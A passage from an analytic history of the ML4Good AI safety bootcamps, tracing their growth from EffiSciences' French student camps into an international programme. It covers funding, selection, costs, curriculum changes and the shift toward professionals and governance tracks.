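EffiSciences also looked for outside supervisors. Its undated *Open application to become an AI safety project mentor* asked for people to supervise groups of one to three students for an hour or two a week over about three months, and told them they would have "a significant chance to create a new AI Safety researcher". That was optimistic for roughly 13 to 26 hours of work. The search for mentors suggests that the organisers did not expect the camp alone to be enough. EffiSciences' *Application to become an AI Safety Project Mentor* invited people with experience in anything from mathematics to AI governance,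 and encouraged those unsure of their skills to apply. It is unclear how many mentors EffiSciences found or what became of their students.

Students who did persist ran into a shortage of places. Dana and colleagues wrote that existing routes into the field were "clogged" and that many students couldn't find a first internship or research programme. Turing Seminar students also often wanted internships in France and found none in AI safety. EffiSciences had one research intern of its own by mid-2023 and hoped to take more. In its later appeal, it said it might fail by training people who then struggled to find internships or jobs.

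In the total of 7.4 full-time equivalents, an hour of private study counts the same as an hour of research, so the figure does not mean there were seven new researchers. Some of the 16 may have been studying because they could not find anything else to do in the field.

### Did getting started matter more than teaching?

Based on their first year, Dana and colleagues concluded that setting people on a path into AI safety ("kickstarting") mattered at least as much as teaching them what they needed to know ("upskilling"). They prioritized kickstarting for the camps.

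The camps plausibly led people into AI safety work. Ten days is too short to turn a beginner into a researcher, so if the camps did change many participants' plans, motivation and new friends probably explain more of the change than technical skill.

The teaching may have been a large part of the camps' kickstart. The talks were meant to get students interested and taught very little, and only about 10 of 250 people stayed in touch. Dana and colleagues blamed the lack of quick feedback and thought one-to-one contact was necessary. The camps offered plenty of contact, but they also offered about 39 hours of technical classes, and students may have become committed partly because they found they could do the work. If so, a camp with less teaching might lead fewer people into AI safety work.

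EffiSciences did not run a camp with similar participants and much less programming for comparison. It also published no before-and-after tests of participants' skills and no survey of what had changed their plans. The claim about kickstarting therefore rests on the organisers' impressions. These have some value because the organisers knew the participants well, but the figures of 16 and 7.4 don't show which part of the camp made the difference.

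## How did the French camps become an international programme?

EffiSciences let other groups copy its course and helped them do it. In June 2023, Dana and colleagues offered to help anyone who wanted to hold a camp in their own country by providing teachers, programmes, logistical advice and notebooks, which are files that mix explanations with code for students to complete. For about two years, national groups organised camps one at a time and raised money for each one separately. ML4Good then became an organisation with its own staff and grants, and in 2025 it planned 12 camps.

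### Lausanne and Germany

The first known camp abroad took place in Switzerland in February 2023. Lausanne AI Alignment (LAIA), a student group at the technical university EPFL, organised it with help from EffiSciences. Dana and colleagues called LAIA a "spinoff" of their own first camp but did not explain the connection. Most likely, one or more participants went home to Lausanne and started the group. If so, the first camp drew some students from outside the founder's university. Carolina Oliveira later guessed that this university was the main source of participants, which could still be true if only one or two came from Lausanne.

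The $21,092 grant that Open Philanthropy recommended for a course in Lausanne probably paid for this camp, although the grant page doesn't mention ML4Good or EffiSciences. LAIA planned another camp for September 2023. That August, Open Philanthropy recommended a larger grant for the Swiss AI Safety Summer Camp. Good Ventures, a foundation that funds many of Open Philanthropy's grants, describes the camp as combining deep learning courses with paper readings, discussions and lectures. The timing and content fit LAIA's plan, but no source found connects the two.

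The programme next expanded to Germany, where Yannick Mühlhäuser, Evander Hammer and Nia Gardner organised a camp with EffiSciences' help. Dana and colleagues wrote as if this camp had already happened, but applications were still open on the day they published their summary. According to ML4Good's *Apply to ML4G Germany*, the deadline was 30 June and the camp would run from 24 August to 3 September 2023.

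The German organisers followed the French model closely. They planned seven days of deep learning, including building a ResNet from scratch, and three days of AI safety literature and projects, much like the outline in EffiSciences' first code repository. They told applicants that motivation mattered more than experience. Participants had to pay for their own travel unless the cost would stop them from attending, and later camps had a similar rule. The organisers also used the web address germany.ml4good.org, so by June 2023 ML4Good had a shared name and website that other countries could also use.

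No report from the German camp has turned up, but it very probably took place. Open Philanthropy first supported the German organisers in June 2023. In May 2024 it recommended €53,000 for another 10-day camp, according to Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Germany* (2024). It would have been unlikely to recommend this grant if the first camp had been cancelled.

### A French camp in English

Meanwhile, EffiSciences opened its own next camp to applicants from abroad. It scheduled the camp for 31 July to 9 August 2023 at Utopia Campus in Chaignes, a Normandy village 40 minutes from Paris by public transport, with applications due by 15 June. The offer had hardly changed, but EffiSciences now put more emphasis on AI safety. In the earlier French call, it had presented the camp as a way for people who wanted to make AI beneficial to learn machine learning. In the new call, it also promised an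 understanding of AI's risks and of the latest safety research.

This announcement is the only direct evidence for the Chaignes camp. EffiSciences had a venue, dates and applicants, so the camp probably went ahead, but no account by an organiser or participant has turned up. It is unknown how many people came or how many of them lived outside France.

The direct reason Dana and colleagues gave for holding camps in English and accepting foreigners was that applicants to the upcoming camps had impressed them. They also wanted to find the best students in countries that had people interested in AI safety but no good way of identifying the most promising. This fits their belief that a few exceptional people would produce most of a camp's impact, since a larger pool should contain more of them. Switching to English was fairly easy because most of the course material was already in English, and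 it allowed the same teachers to work in several countries.

The argument is plausible, but there was little evidence for it in June 2023. Strong applicants don't necessarily benefit more from a camp, and some might have entered the field anyway. A camp advertised in English to an international audience may also have been worse at reaching French students who had never heard about the gravest risks from AI.

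### From separate camps to one organisation

The camps kept spreading in 2024. ML4Good advertised a British camp for 31 August to 10 September and another camp in Germany. Open Philanthropy recommended £82,300 to Dandelion Labs for two British camps, on an unknown date. In a call for a Colombian camp, apparently from late 2024, ML4Good also listed Brazil. Dana and colleagues had named Italy and India as possible next countries. Italy had joined the list by 2025, but India is not on any list found.

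In January 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of £114,504 to ML4Good itself. Open Philanthropy's *ML4Good* (2025) describes this grant as following the funder's May 2024 support, which went to Effective Altruism Germany. The funder therefore seems to have seen the new organisation as a continuation of the national camps. ML4Good probably began to manage its own money between the two grants, but no source found says when it separated from EffiSciences.

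Oliveira joined just after ML4Good became a full-time operation. She told Gaspar in 2025 that only she and "Nia" were full-time staff and that everyone else was a contractor. Nia is presumably Nia Gardner, one of the organisers of the 2023 German camp, which was one of the first copies of the French course.

A much larger grant followed after January 2025. According to Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy recommended £709,496 over two years, or about £355,000 a year (€408,000 at €1.15 to the pound). Oliveira put the average budget of a camp at about €30,000, so the grant would cover 12 camps a year, at a total of €360,000. It is unclear whether the €30,000 includes a share of the two permanent salaries.

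Oliveira also thought that camps had probably cost more before ML4Good became a full-time organisation, because nobody had set up routines for running them. This can't be right for the founding camps if they cost only about €16,000 each, but it fits the camps in between, which she was more likely to know about. The 2024 German grant was €53,000 for one camp, and the British grant came to about £41,000 per camp. These figures may overstate the saving, because grants are not the same as spending and Oliveira said that British venues were very expensive.

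### How the later camps differed

The table compares the founding camps with what ML4Good advertised, or Oliveira described, for 2025 and 2026.

| Feature | Founding camps | Camps of 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length, including arrival and departure | About 10 days | 11 days for the July 2025 camp, 9 days in 2026 |
| Participants | 16 to 20 | About 20 |
| Audience | Students in France | Students and professionals from the surrounding world region |
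| Language | Probably French, with English exercises | English |
| Requirements | A year of higher education with mathematics, a little programming | In 2026, a first step into AI safety; some technical background for the technical track |
| Selection | Written form; number of applicants unknown | Written form, then about 40 interviews from 130 to 150 applications |
| Teaching staff | Two teachers | At least one teacher and usually two to four assistants |
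| Preparation | None mentioned | 10 to 20 hours |
| Average cost per participant | About €900 | About €1,500 |
| Content | Mostly programming, then reading and a project | Separate technical and governance tracks |

The camps became shorter, but by less than the advertised lengths suggest. ML4Good still described a 10-day course in its application form for early 2025, and ML4Good (2026) offered eight days. The organisers apparently left a day out of both figures. The 2026 camps lasted nine calendar days (2 to 10 September, for example), one fewer than in the programme EffiSciences attached to its French call.

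About 13 to 15% of applicants got a place in 2025. Until recently, ML4Good selected applicants using only a written form, as EffiSciences had. It added interviews because applicants had begun to use language models to write their answers, which made their motivation hard to judge. Each interview took about 15 minutes and had three or four questions, mostly about the applicant's motivation and plans. Technical background counted for less, as it had in 2022.

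The higher cost is probably due more to paid staff than to comfort. Oliveira said the largest expense was people, including teachers, assistants and sometimes a chef, followed by the venue. The founding camps' €900 may not have included the teachers' pay. ML4Good has also run an eight-day camp for 20 people for €22,000, or €1,100 each, fairly close to the founding figure. With a teacher and two to four assistants, a camp has about four to seven participants per member of the teaching staff, compared with eight to ten in the founding camps.

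The shift from students towards professionals matters more. Oliveira said that ML4Good's board had come to expect advanced AI sooner and wanted people who could contribute without first going through several fellowships. Professionals were also easier to place in jobs, whereas many of EffiSciences' students had struggled to find a first internship. By spring 2026, ML4Good was especially keen to hear from "early- to late-career professionals", and it advertised camps in South Africa and Canada as well as Europe.

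For its autumn 2026 camps, ML4Good also wanted people who had already taken a course in AI safety, attended a local group's events or read extensively about it. The first camps had introduced many of their students to the subject. People who already know something about AI safety may find work in the field sooner, but they are also more likely to have entered it without the camp. A high success rate among them would therefore be weaker evidence of the camp's effect.

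Follow-up after the camps decreased. EffiSciences had tried study groups, but in 2025 Oliveira said there was little follow-up beyond occasional meetups and updates. ML4Good also asked participants to commit to filling in surveys after the camp, though no such surveys are known from the founding camps.

### What the founders passed on

The international programme's clearest inheritance from the French camps is its basic format, a free course for about 20 people who live together, work intensively and finish with a project. Some of the same people also stayed involved. Segerie was due to teach at the first governance camp in July 2025, three years after the course began. LAIA is the only known case of people from a founding camp organising another camp, although there may have been others.

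Part of the technical course also survived. ML4Good's second code repository has exercises on PyTorch, optimisers, hyperparameters, adversarial attacks, transformers, Grad-CAM and vanilla policy gradient, all of which were in the French programme. The overlap in subjects does not show how much of the original code remained.

ML4Good credits both MLAB and ARENA in this repository. ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) is a longer and more technical course for people who want to do alignment research. Oliveira said ML4Good had adapted some of its material directly, but the repository doesn't show which exercises came from ARENA. Several of the repository's exercises have "normal" and "hard" versions, which would help in a group of both beginners and experienced programmers.

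Some of the newer exercises cover subjects that EffiSciences had dropped from MLAB to save time. One is on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model to give answers that people rate highly. Companies use it to turn a model that only continues text into a helpful chatbot. Another covers induction heads, parts of a transformer that detect a repeated sequence and predict that it will continue as it did before.

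The repository also has exercises on A2C, a reinforcement learning method that reduces vanilla policy gradient's tendency to reinforce bad actions along with good ones. A2C compares the reward with what the agent would normally expect. In a simple form, it weights each action by:

$$\hat{A}_t = R_t - V(s_t)$$

$R_t$ is the reward the agent collects from time $t$ onwards. $V(s_t)$ is an estimate, learned during training, of how much it usually collects from the situation $s_t$. Suppose the agent usually earns 10 points from some position in a game, but this time it makes a certain move and earns 8. Then $R_t - V(s_t)$ is −2, so training makes that move less likely. Vanilla policy gradient would have made it more likely, because 8 is positive.

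ML4Good added governance to its camps gradually. The founding camps included talks on AI's possible harms to society, and in 2023 Dana and colleagues planned to encourage more governance projects at the end of future camps. By summer 2024 ML4Good was advertising governance as part of the course. It then announced a separate governance camp for 17 to 27 July 2025, which required no technical knowledge. Oliveira expected about 40% of that camp's curriculum to come from the technical course, with new workshops on subjects such as communicating with lawmakers and the public. Four of the ten camps in ML4Good's spring and autumn 2026 calls were on governance and strategy.

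ML4Good moved further from the original student audience in September 2026. *What I learnt co-leading an AI Safety bootcamp for legal and governance* (Hernandez, 2026) describes a five-day residential seminar that ML4Good held in East Sussex, England, with the company EquiStamp. Its 19 participants were senior legal, governance and risk professionals from 12 jurisdictions. They studied how companies train, test and safeguard the most advanced models, and applied this to their own work, such as buying AI systems and checking vendors' safety claims. In one way, the seminar was closer to the founding camps than ML4Good's other 2026 courses were, because the organisers wanted people with little or no previous contact with AI safety.

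More changes may follow in 2027. In its application form for teachers, ML4Good mentions a camp for founders and asks for teachers who have both started an organisation and worked on AI safety. It also asks applicants to describe any expertise in biosecurity, one of EffiSciences' original subjects, but it is unclear whether ML4Good plans a separate biosecurity camp.
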